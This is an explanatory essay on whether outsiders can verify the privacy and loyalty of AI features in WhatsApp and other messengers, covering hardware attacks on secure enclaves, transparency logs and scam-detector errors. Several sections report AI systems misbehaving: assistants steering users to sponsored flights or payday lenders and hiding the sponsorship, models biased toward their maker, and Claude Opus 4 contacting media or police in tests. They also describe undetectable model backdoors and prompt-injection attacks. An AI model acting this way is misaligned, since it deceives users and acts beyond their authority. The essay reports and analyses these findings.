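After the two reviews, other researchers published physical attacks on this kind of hardware. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit board, built for about $50, that sits between a processor and its memory and secretly redirects data. On Intel machines, the board let the researchers read protected memory. On AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology Meta uses, it defeated attestation, so a machine they had tampered with could pass as untouched. The board works only with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) later described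 an attack on newer DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. That attack recovered keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations, and a signing key from a program inside an AMD TEE. Intel and AMD both replied that such physical attacks fall outside what their products are meant to prevent.

Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks improbable because they require physical access, special tools, expertise and time, though the tools now seem less of an obstacle. They also assumed that phones would accept only machines belonging to Meta, and Meta now says it logs the identities of authorized machines. This should stop a criminal from posing as Meta with a key extracted from his own AMD processor, but it would not stop a hardware attack by Meta, which owns the authorized machines.

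The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, bases its objection on this point. It sees Meta as the main threat, since a court order, political pressure or commercial interest could turn the company against its users. Suppose a government forced Meta to extract the secret signing key from one of its servers. Any computer with that signing key could then be used to certify an encryption key held outside the TEE as if it were inside. Ben's phone would accept that encryption key and encrypt his messages for a machine whose operator could read them.

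The ACLU's evidence is uneven. The ACLU cites Battering RAM, which is directly relevant, but also TPM-Fail, a 2019 attack on a different kind of security chip. It also treats Advanced Chat Privacy as an implicit admission that AI features leak data, but a company can let people refuse a feature without conceding that it is unsafe. The main argument still holds despite these weaknesses, because it depends only on one successful extraction by a company with unlimited access to its own machines.

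Such an attack would suit mass collection better than spying on Ben. Anonymous routing should prevent Meta from steering his requests to the compromised machine, so Meta would have to wait for one to arrive there by chance. If one machine in a thousand were compromised and each request went to a random machine, Meta would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of catching at least one of his next 500 requests. While it waited, it would be reading strangers' messages. It could improve its odds by running many fake servers with the same stolen key.

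Extracting a key doesn't alter any software, so it would leave no trace in the log. Hess and colleagues recommended seals that show tampering, a record of who has had custody of each processor and, in the longer term, a way for third parties to verify the physical security. Meta says it uses industry-standard controls at its data centers and monitors the machines for signs of compromise. It acknowledges that when a model needs several of Meta's current NVIDIA chips, data passes between them unencrypted. To protect that data, Meta relies partly on the speed of the connection and the lack of commercial equipment that could intercept it.

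### The dispute over the log

Cloudflare keeps the log but doesn't vouch for the software in it. According to Cloudflare, its auditor signs a digest (a fingerprint), the time it received the request, and an epoch number that rises with each new entry. The signature therefore shows that Meta had submitted a certain fingerprint by a certain time. Finding out what the program does requires examining the program itself.

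Meta divides the log into separate lists, called namespaces, for items such as the base system, the language model and withdrawn versions. A Secorizon report published in May 2026 examined 40 of these namespaces and found that 30 were still at their initial epoch and the other ten had never been initialized, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

That is hard to reconcile with Meta's description of the system. According to its October white paper, Meta publishes the list of withdrawn versions every three hours, which should add about eight entries a day to that namespace. It releases a new base system about once a week. A namespace in regular use could not stay at its first entry for long, and phones should refuse to connect once the old signatures expire.

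There may be an innocent explanation. Secorizon could have looked at namespaces that Meta had reserved but never used, or the public interface may not have displayed the current entries. The second would still be a fault, because outsiders can't use a log they can't read. TechRepublic notes that the findings don't show Meta could read anyone's chats, and includes no reply from Meta.

An ordinary user could help settle this. If Ben turns on WhatsApp's reports about Private Processing and requests a summary, his report will list the namespace, epoch and signature time for the software that handled the request. Researchers can compare these details with the entries Cloudflare shows. If they match, Secorizon was probably looking at unused lists. If the entries are missing from Cloudflare, Meta isn't giving outsiders the promised means of checking.

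The log also provides weaker guarantees than the term "transparency log" may suggest. Many such logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single short value. Anyone who saved last month's value can demand proof that today's log still contains every entry from last month. Meta says in a footnote to the white paper that its log is instead "a simple log maintained by a third party", so users have to trust Cloudflare not to remove an entry or show different people different lists. Hess and colleagues reported this reliance on a single honest party as a minor finding. They urged that public tools be built to automatically collect, check and archive the entries, so that outsiders could notice if one disappeared.

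Showing different people different lists is called a split-view attack. NCC Group (2024) reviewed another WhatsApp system, which stores users' contacts, and found that rogue namespaces would have made this attack possible. An insider could then have gone after users' secrets with less risk of being noticed. Trail of Bits found similar problems in Private Processing. Meta hadn't enforced the boundaries between namespaces, entries didn't expire, and some digests ignored how files were arranged. Meta fixed all three problems, which would have prevented researchers from compiling a reliable list of all the software in use.

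With those fixes, a special version for Ben would need its own log entry. But weekly releases make new entries routine, so one more would attract little attention until somebody obtained the program and examined it.

### From a fingerprint to the program

If the hashes match, Ben's phone and Carla's have the same Scam Alert model, because Meta uses SHA-256 and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. But the hash doesn't reveal what the model looks for. A model that flagged every mention of a political party would also have a valid hash, and Meta could log it like any other.

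The same limitation applies to the AI models and system prompts that Meta keeps private in Private Processing. Meta gives "eligible" researchers the rest of the server software as binaries, the form that a machine runs. Binaries are much harder to understand than source code, the text that programmers write.

Publishing the source code would help, but researchers would also need to know that the binary came from it. A *reproducible build* lets them check this, because anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file with the same hash. This takes some care, since ordinary tools often insert the date or arrange files in a different order. Signal has supported reproducible builds of its Android app since 2016. Hess and colleagues found that the public could not reproduce Private Processing's server images from public sources, and Trail of Bits said that Meta had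 made progress but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that fully verifiable transparency would require open source code and reproducible builds for every component. Until then, they wrote, users have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behavior in the closed parts, to guard its signing keys and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. By NCC Group's standard, the system doesn't yet meet Meta's own principle that "users and security researchers" must be able to verify its guarantees independently.

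When an update contains a security fix that another company hasn't announced yet, Meta may withhold the binary from researchers, typically for up to 90 days. Meta's base system expires after weeks, so a version could process people's messages and go out of use before outsiders could inspect it. Meta archives each release, so researchers might still find a problem later, but too late to help people who had already sent messages. Hess and colleagues proposed that Meta have an independent reviewer examine such updates immediately and publish the result.

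Reviewing the system also takes a lot of work. Six professionals with the source code needed a month to review one version. The ACLU asks who will pay for such reviews as the system grows. Meta's bug bounty program pays outsiders who report flaws. That encourages people to search for dramatic failures, but offers little to someone who spends weeks confirming that an update is harmless.

### Testing Scam Alert's weights

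Meta writes that it publishes Scam Alert's weights so that independent researchers can verify the model's purpose. But in its more detailed description, only the hashes go into a public log. "Experienced AI/ML researchers" receive the weights through the bug bounty program, which Meta planned to expand, so access depends on Meta accepting them. In principle, a skilled user could also extract the model from a phone, since it runs there. Meta could remove the ambiguity by offering the files to anyone who wants them.

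With the weights, researchers can run the model on as many messages as they like without Meta knowing which ones, and they can study its internal calculations. They could write thousands of messages about protests, abortion or tax and see whether any set off the warning.

Testing can still miss rare failures. If the model wrongly flags a fraction p of messages, the chance that n randomly chosen messages all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to be at least 5%, p can't be much larger than 3/n. A million tests with no wrong flags would therefore leave researchers about 95% confident that the true rate was below three in a million. At that rate, the model could still wrongly flag 3,000 messages in a billion.

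This calculation assumes that nobody has hidden the failures on purpose. Jain and colleagues' image matcher, which secretly recognized one person's face, passed ordinary tests because the testers would have needed photos of that person to expose it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a backdoor can be much harder to detect. The model's maker uses a secret key to make a small change to any input, and the change works as a digital signature. When the model finds this signature, it gives whatever answer the maker wants. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers has no realistic chance of finding an input that reveals the backdoor.

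In a scam detector, such a backdoor could let the maker exempt certain messages from warnings. A corrupt insider might sell the exemption to a gang, whose messages would then pass while similar ones from other criminals were flagged. Researchers with the weights would have a better chance of catching this kind of backdoor, because the part that checks signatures has to be somewhere in the model. But Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with the weights and the training data, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard. They proved this only for some simple kinds of model, so it doesn't show that anyone could hide such a backdoor in Scam Alert. Still, because of this result, nobody can promise that enough inspection will always reveal a hidden purpose in any model.

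### What cryptography can prove about a list

Checking a list of forbidden images is easier in one respect than checking an AI, because each entry is a separate item that someone can prove something about. But nobody can publish the images. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents ways to check a system like the one Apple once planned, which compares users' pictures with a secret list of known abuse images.

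In the first method, outside organizations certify the list, and phones can check that they approved the version in use. A government that wanted to secretly add a picture would then need those organizations' cooperation. The second method lets the operator prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list without revealing what is. A newspaper could ask for such a proof about a famous protest photo. The third ensures that people whose pictures were falsely matched eventually find out, even if the system doesn't tell them at the time.

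These assurances are stronger than those from a log of hashes because they cover what is on the list as well as whether everybody has the same one. Scheffler and colleagues don't present them as a complete answer. The certifying organizations could make mistakes or give in to pressure. A proof about one protest photo doesn't show whether others are on the list, so somebody has to think of the right picture to ask about. The methods also don't carry over neatly to a classifier, which has no list of entries. Cryptography could prove that a certain model produced a certain score, but not that the model detects only scams, because that claim isn't precise enough to prove.

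For compulsory scanning, the third method may be the most useful. A law could require that people eventually learn about false matches and that the software enforce this requirement. A government that wanted to keep such matches secret would then have to change the system as well as its policy.

### The app and the phone underneath

All of Meta's checks depend on the WhatsApp app, which Meta could alter without changing the logged server software. Ben's report might not help either, because the same app produces it, and an altered app could leave out anything it sent secretly.

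WhatsApp's source code is closed. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that Meta considers it "publicly available" because anyone can download the finished app, but that verifying the app's behavior this way would take a lot of work. Outsiders have done some of that work. King's College London's *WhatsApp still vulnerable to security flaws discovered almost a decade ago* describes a study in which researchers reverse-engineered the app, wrote their own description of its encryption and compared this with WhatsApp's white paper. They proved that WhatsApp provides end-to-end encryption if several mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

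The study shows that outsiders can check a closed app. But it examined the encryption protocols, which change slowly, whereas a company can change an AI feature in any update. The researchers also found old weaknesses still in place, so a publicly known flaw doesn't always get fixed.

Meta already offers a better check for people who use WhatsApp in a web browser, an optional extension called Code Verify. It compares the code that reaches the browser with a hash held by Cloudflare, so a version made for one person would set off a warning. The phone apps would need a similar check by software that Meta doesn't control, such as the operating system or the app store. Reproducible builds would be better still, although they are harder on iPhones because Apple encrypts the apps it distributes.

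The same problem exists in the operating system. Apple publishes the server software for Private Cloud Compute and gives researchers tools to run it on a Mac, so they can examine how it handles requests. But iOS controls what is collected from Ben's screen and whether it is sent, and Apple keeps most of the iOS code closed. Android's core is open source, but Gemini and the other Google apps included on most Android phones are closed.

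Researchers can still take the system software apart, or watch when a phone connects to Apple or Google and how much data it sends. But encryption hides the content of that data, so they may see that Siri sent something but not whether it included Amira's message. Signal's developers spent months on such work, and they would have to repeat at least part of it whenever an update changed an assistant.

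## Whose interests do the assistants follow?

Even if Signal's developers could see everything Siri sent to Apple, they would learn only where Amira's message went, not whether the answer Ben got was good for him. An assistant can keep every word private and still recommend the wrong flight because an airline paid for the recommendation.

Loyalty is a word for people, but researchers can test software for something similar. An assistant is loyal to Ben in this sense if it meets three conditions:

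1. It pursues his aims. If he asks for the cheapest way to visit Amira, the answer shouldn't depend on which airline pays the company.
2. It reveals conflicts of interest, such as a commission on one of the flights.
3. It doesn't act for other people, or pass information to them, without his permission.

Encryption and sealed servers help only with passing on information. They do nothing to stop bad advice or a hidden commission.

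### A legal duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers owe their clients loyalty because clients depend on them and can't easily judge their work. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should owe their users similar duties. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They proposed forbidding companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

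Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, offers a more specific version. Suppose Ben lets an assistant spend up to $1,000 on a phone. It finds the same phone for $700 and for $850, and buys the $850 one because the assistant's maker earns a commission on that sale. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats such a purchase as a problem because Ben didn't get the best deal possible, even though he paid less than his limit. The article also warns that a company could violate the principle of loyalty by giving its agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

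Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and if the company depends on advertising, it profits from influencing its users. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty of loyalty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies. Supporters of the duty can reply that directors have to obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a duty to users would come first. This deals with the legal conflict, but the company would still have a commercial reason to be disloyal, and a court would have to find the disloyalty before punishing it.

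In a messenger, even a perfectly loyal assistant would serve Ben's interests, not Amira's. If they were quarrelling over an inheritance, the assistant might search years of her messages for something he could use against her. She would need a separate protection, such as a duty of confidentiality towards everyone whose messages the assistant reads.

### What Meta gains from ordinary AI chats

When someone types a question to Meta AI in an ordinary WhatsApp chat, Meta receives it in readable form and may use it for training. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would also use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see, starting that December. The change initially excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea. On WhatsApp, it applied only to people who had linked their account to Meta's other apps.

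If Ben lived elsewhere and had linked his account, Meta could show him ads for boots after he asked about hiking trails near Amira's house. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and some other sensitive subjects to target ads. A question about Amira's test result should therefore not affect his ads, but Meta would still receive the question.

Private Processing is different because it deletes the text after each request. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* concludes that Meta therefore can't train future models on it. Meta's public documents don't address advertising explicitly, but Christakis and Swire infer that Meta can't base ads on content it can't read. That inference is reasonable for the present design, but Meta could change the design, for example by letting a program in the TEE send out a label such as "interested in hiking". The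 new software should then appear in the log.

Even the present design does not prevent biased advice. Meta could put a sponsor's name in the system prompt, and the model could recommend that sponsor to Ben without Meta learning what he asked. Nothing suggests that Meta does this, but it keeps the system prompts private, so outsiders can't check them.

When Meta AI's button reached European WhatsApp users in spring 2025, they had no way to remove it. WhatsApp told the BBC that the feature was optional, since nobody has to press the button. Ignoring the button does protect people, but its place in the app still gives Meta a large advantage over other companies' assistants.

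### The dispute over rival chatbots

In mid-October 2025, Meta went further and banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from its WhatsApp Business interface, which businesses use to exchange messages with customers. People had been able to message chatbots such as ChatGPT through it. The new policy left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta*.

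Italy's competition authority was already investigating how prominently Meta had placed its assistant in the app. It ordered Meta to suspend the ban while the case continued. The European Commission opened its own investigation in December and extended it to Italy in April 2026. The Italian authority then lost jurisdiction, so it closed its case, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported on June 8.

That March, Meta let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (The Straits Times, 2026, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*).

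The order is an interim measure, which the Commission can impose before it has decided whether a company broke the law. It lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. The Commission provisionally believes that WhatsApp has dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, and that Meta abused this position by closing a system it had built for others and previously let them use.

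Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product free at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The order restores the conditions that applied before the ban, when service messages were free, and it also covers small companies that the fee might have driven out. Still, it is odd for a regulator to require free service for a company as rich as OpenAI. The Commission later published its full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them.

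The order lets Ben choose which company's assistant he consults, which helps if one serves him better than another. But he would be messaging a business, which would receive his question. If he pasted in Amira's message, he would be giving it to OpenAI instead of Meta. He might also still see ads, since OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026.

### Recommending the sponsor's flight

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a company's interests conflict with the user's. They had 23 models play the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged the models to favor certain airlines but didn't require it. A user asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at roughly half the price. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and picked the sponsors at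 random so that a model's preference for a particular airline wouldn't distort the results.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 50%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to which company's assistant is best today.

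The models also treated users differently depending on how wealthy they seemed. They recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users whose occupation suggested they were well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poorer. The sponsored flight cost more and was no better, though a richer traveler may care less about the price. An assistant that can read Ben's chats could estimate his income much more accurately than these models, which had only a few details about each user.

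To see whether the models favored the sponsor only because they were instructed to, Wu and colleagues told them to serve only the customer. Most then recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case, often choosing the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. For most models, then, the recommendation depends a good deal on what the company writes in a prompt the user never sees.

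In another test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the assistant to book it. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative anyway. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to disclose it 98% of the time, although it was among the models least likely to recommend the sponsor in the first experiment. A model can therefore give fairly good advice and still fail to reveal a conflict of interest.

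In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on ten openly downloadable models and two older ones from OpenAI. They first measured a sponsored recommendation rate of only 4.7%, because the AI model judging the answers reached its word limit before giving a verdict. After they fixed this and other errors, the ten open models averaged 46.9%. The general result held up, but a small mistake in such a test can make an assistant look loyal to its user.

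They also found that users had a simple defense, which was to ask for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. This cut the rate to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the two from OpenAI. Ben could easily ask for such a table, but he would have to suspect that he needed one.

A table is less useful when the product itself is harmful. Maier and colleagues also had a user in financial distress ask for help while the system prompt told the assistant to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 95.8% of theirs. The researchers counted these cases with a keyword search, which would also count answers that warned against such a loan, but they estimated that fewer than 2% of the cases were affected. *AI loyalty* (2020), an early argument for designing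 assistants without conflicts of interest, accepts that steering someone to a slightly worse product does relatively little harm. Steering someone in financial distress to a payday lender could do a lot of harm.

### Whether people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the effect on people. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalog, using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly labeled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

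Afterwards, they asked whether the system had favored any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score in the table is the average share of each person's guesses that were right, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
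| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, but having the chatbot argue for them nearly tripled their share compared with the search page. Labels reduced that share only slightly, and the drop could have been due to chance. This is a problem for laws that rely on disclosure, because a company could disclose its conflict of interest and still steer most of its customers.

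The five models in this study showed no clear differences in how well they persuaded people. Wu and colleagues found large differences between models when they only encouraged them to favor a sponsor, but here the researchers explicitly ordered the models to persuade. An assistant's good default behavior may not protect Ben much if the company that runs it orders it to persuade him.

People were mostly content with their choices. Before they learned about the sponsorship, people the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as others to keep their book rather than take a dollar. Learning about it reduced the share who kept the book by about five percentage points. The persuasion may have done them little harm, since many books would have suited them. A dollar may also have been too little to reveal much regret. The study can't show how people would react to biased advice about a loan or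 a medical treatment.

### Favoring the company that made the model

An assistant can also favor its own maker without being told to. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. The imagined user mentioned in passing that they might invest in an AI company. The researchers changed only the company's name and compared the answers.

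Anthropic's Claude models gave a lower probability of a crash when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude's written reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely mentioned that it had affected the estimate. In a similar test about whether today's methods would lead to human-level AI, Claude's reasoning mostly didn't mention any bias.

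No single answer can prove this kind of bias, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Betley and colleagues instead estimated the fraction of biased answers from the totals:

*fraction biased = (f − b) / (1 − b)*

Here *b* is the share of answers that favor the maker when the question names another company, and *f* is the share when it names the maker. If *b* is 50% and *f* is 80%, the formula gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60%. Ben can't do this calculation because he asks once and gets only one answer.

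Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models and so were more likely to find Claude's weaknesses. In another experiment, they asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labeled as an older Claude model's than to those labeled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Asking for fair grades removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

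An obvious test would be to ask Meta AI whether to leave WhatsApp for Signal. *Relative Bias* (2025) ran a similar test with ten questions on subjects that might embarrass Meta. The Meta AI chatbot's answers clearly differed from those of other companies' models, while answers from the open version of Llama 4, the model behind the chatbot, did not, so the difference probably came from something Meta had added to the product. The chatbot could have been evading the questions rather than praising Meta, and ten questions are very few. Meta has also changed models since then, and Incognito Chat launched with Muse Spark.

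Bias in a summary would be harder to notice than bias in advice. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of tests for manipulative behavior in chatbots, includes requests to summarize or reword an opinion without changing it. One of these requests is to summarize a sentence that supports the death penalty. If WhatsApp's summary made Amira's side of a family argument sound milder than it was, Ben might never find out, because he asked for the summary to avoid reading the messages.

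### Instructions in a stranger's message

An assistant can work against Ben without Meta or a sponsor being involved. A language model receives his request and the messages he wants it to read as a single text, and it can't reliably separate instructions from the rest. Prompt injection, one of the reasons for Meta's limit on web searches, exploits this weakness. An attacker only has to get text in front of the assistant, and anyone who has Ben's number can do that by sending him a message.

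The possible damage depends on what the assistant can do. Scam Alert's model produces only a score, so a cleverly worded message could at worst avoid a warning or cause a false one. A summary could leave something out or include a lie. An assistant with permission to read other apps and send messages could pass Amira's test result to the attacker.

Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on products in use. In 2024, the security firm PromptArmor reported that an attacker could use the AI in Slack, a workplace messenger, to get information from private channels. Slack released a fix and said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that outside content could make Google's Gemini act against its user, including on Android phones. Google responded with defenses including filtering suspicious content and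 asking users to confirm sensitive actions.

These measures make attacks harder, but they don't give the model a reliable way to tell instructions from information. Confirmation also works only if the user can tell that something is wrong. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a commercial form of the attack, in which a seller's content steers an assistant towards the seller's goals. The attack doesn't require false claims about the products, new permissions for the assistant, or any knowledge of the user. In some conversations, the influence lasted until the user authorized the final decision, so a confirmation button wouldn't have protected users whom the assistant had already persuaded.

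This is a good reason to give an assistant as little access as its task requires. It also complicates any duty of loyalty. If a stranger's message makes Ben's assistant act against his interests, the company hasn't been disloyal in the ordinary sense, though it may have been careless in connecting his private chats to a model that strangers can instruct.

### Models that contact the authorities

A model might also report someone without orders from its maker, a government or an attacker. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that in some tests Claude Opus 4 had tried to contact the media or law enforcement when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing. These tests gave the model control of a computer and instructions that encouraged it to act boldly. SnitchBench, a benchmark described in *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026), measures how often agents with email tools contact government authorities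 or the media after they see evidence of great harm.

Such tests show what a model may do when it has evidence of wrongdoing and a way to report it, but a deployed assistant may have neither. The model that writes WhatsApp's summaries returns its text to Ben and, as Meta describes the system, has no tool for emailing the police. It could score badly on SnitchBench and still be unable to report anyone from inside WhatsApp. It might add a warning or refuse to summarize a conversation, but only Ben would see that.

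The results matter more for system assistants, some of which can already send messages for their users. Even for them, a high score wouldn't measure how often the assistant reports people in practice, because the tests present strong evidence of a serious crime, while real chats are full of jokes, song lyrics and half-explained quarrels. The results also depend on the prompt, and a company can tell its assistant never to contact anyone without the user's approval.

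A low score wouldn't be conclusive either because, as with Scam Alert's model, tests can miss a rare failure that would still happen every day in a popular assistant. A technical restriction that requires Ben's approval for every message would be a more reliable safeguard, as long as the model couldn't bypass it.

Some people would want an assistant to act if it found a plan to hurt a child. A human agent's duty of loyalty doesn't extend to helping with a crime, and an assistant can likewise refuse to help or urge its user to call the police. But it would be a much bigger step for the assistant to contact the police itself, because it may have misunderstood a message. It usually can't investigate further, whereas Ben could phone Amira about an alarming message and ask what she meant. Any legal duty to report falls on the company, which can have a person check the case first if it can read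 the messages.

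## How often are warnings and summaries wrong, and who pays for the errors?

Even a simple detector like Scam Alert's will misread some messages. How often its warnings are wrong depends on how good the model is and how rare scams are.

In an example with made-up numbers, strangers send WhatsApp users one billion messages, of which 0.1%, or one million, are scams. A detector catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. Each wrongly flagged message is a *false positive*, so the false-positive rate is 1%.

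The detector gives 900,000 correct warnings. But 1% of the other 999 million messages is almost 10 million, so only about 8% of its warnings are right. In general:

*share of warnings that are right = (s × d) / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)*

Here *s* is the share of messages that are scams, *d* is the share of scams the detector catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate. Lowering *f* makes a big difference.

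| False-positive rate | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900,000 | 9,990,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900,000 | 999,000 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900,000 | 99,900 | 90% |

The table assumes that all three detectors miss the same 100,000 scams, which makes the detectors with lower false-positive rates look better than they are. Developers can lower that rate by raising the score at which the model flags a message, but then the model misses more scams.

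### When the flag goes to the police

With the weakest of these detectors, people see 11 false warnings for every correct one. If each false warning takes up ten seconds, other people lose less than two minutes for each scam flagged. That is a small loss if the correct warning saves the victim's money. The bigger danger is that people get used to false warnings and ignore the correct one. False warnings also harm honest senders. If Carla believes a false warning about Ben's car, he loses a buyer and never learns why.

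Now suppose the detector sends the messages it flags to the police. They would receive almost ten million harmless messages along with the 900,000 scams. If officers spent five minutes on each harmless one, that would take more than 830,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 500 officers. Carla can dismiss a false warning quickly because she remembers that she contacted Ben first, but an officer who has only Ben's message doesn't know that.

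Even the best detector in the table would send the police about 100,000 harmless messages. It would be an excellent source of warnings, but one in ten of its reports would be about someone who had done nothing wrong.

The harm from a mistake changes in the same way for pictures. If a phone mistakes a holiday photo for a nude, its owner can dismiss a warning with one tap, but a filter that the owner can't override blocks the photo. Apple and Google don't appear to have published error rates for their nudity detectors, so outsiders can't say how often this would happen under Britain's planned blocking law.

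### Scam detectors in tests

Meta's technical description of Scam Alert gives no error rate. Meta says there that counting what users do after a warning is essential for measuring the false-positive rate, but these counts only show roughly what share of warnings was wrong. If users mark 20% of flagged chats as trusted, for example, about 20% of the warnings were wrong. To calculate the false-positive rate, Meta would also need to know how many harmless messages the model had checked. The counts include neither that number nor missed scams, which produce no warning. Meta could measure both the false-positive rate and the share of scams missed on a set of test messages and publish the results. Google doesn't seem to have published an error rate for its Scam Detection.

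The best recent independent test is *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), which asked four language models whether each of a set of texts looked like a scam. The set combined 175,430 scam messages that people had posted on Reddit with harmless everyday conversations from a public collection.

Meta's LLaMA 3.3 did best, missing 6.9% of the scams and wrongly flagging 0.5% of the harmless texts. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Mistral Fraud, a model trained specifically to detect fraud, wrongly flagged 60.2% of the harmless texts. The researchers concluded that none of the four was good enough to deploy, since working spam filters typically keep both kinds of error below 1%.

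If scams made up 0.1% of messages, as in the example above, only about 16% of LLaMA 3.3's warnings would be right. The real figure could well be lower, because the harmless texts were chats about general topics. They didn't include the parcel notices, bank alerts and messages from new landlords that look most like scams.

However, these models are no longer the newest, and the researchers gave them only a one-line instruction to imitate an ordinary user. The results are also weak evidence of how well Scam Alert works. LLaMA 3.3 took up 120 GB and ran on a data-center chip, whereas Meta's model has to fit on a phone but performs only one task.

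The models handled fake parcel and toll notices well because scammers reuse the same wording. They struggled with romance scams and especially with "wrong number" scams, in which a stranger pretends to have texted the wrong person to start a conversation. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of suspicious texts reported by phone users, found that wrong-number scams were the most common type. A detector can do well on obvious scams and still miss many of the ones people receive.

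Some scams also got past GPT-5 because its online service refused to assess messages with "inappropriate content", such as swearing. This affected almost 4% of the scam messages, and a scammer could exploit it by adding a rude word.

Checking the links in a message doesn't make up for these gaps. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* looked up 31,288 links from the scams on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 70 security tools. VirusTotal had no record of anyone analyzing 22,344 of them. No tool had ever flagged 64% of the rest.

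Scam Alert's training data comes from user reports, which contain errors of their own. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* sorted about 530,000 different texts and found that only 40% were clear scams. Another 35% were unwanted advertising, and just over 1% were login codes. The researchers couldn't classify the remaining 23%. If Meta trained on such reports without sorting them first, its model could learn to flag unwanted advertising as a scam.

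### Other languages and dialects

Scam Alert started with English, and most of the independent evidence covers only English too. The Reddit messages came mainly from the United States and Canada, and the researchers excluded those in other languages, such as Chinese and Spanish, which made up less than 1%. They warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere, because scams differ in wording, payment methods and the social customs they exploit.

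Earlier research on fraud detection used spelling mistakes as one sign of fraud. A model that has learned this could flag an honest landlord who writes English as a second language and miss a gang that uses a chatbot to correct its grammar.

Sap and colleagues found a similar problem in software for detecting abusive language. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), they showed that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English. No comparable test of a messenger's scam warnings seems to be public.

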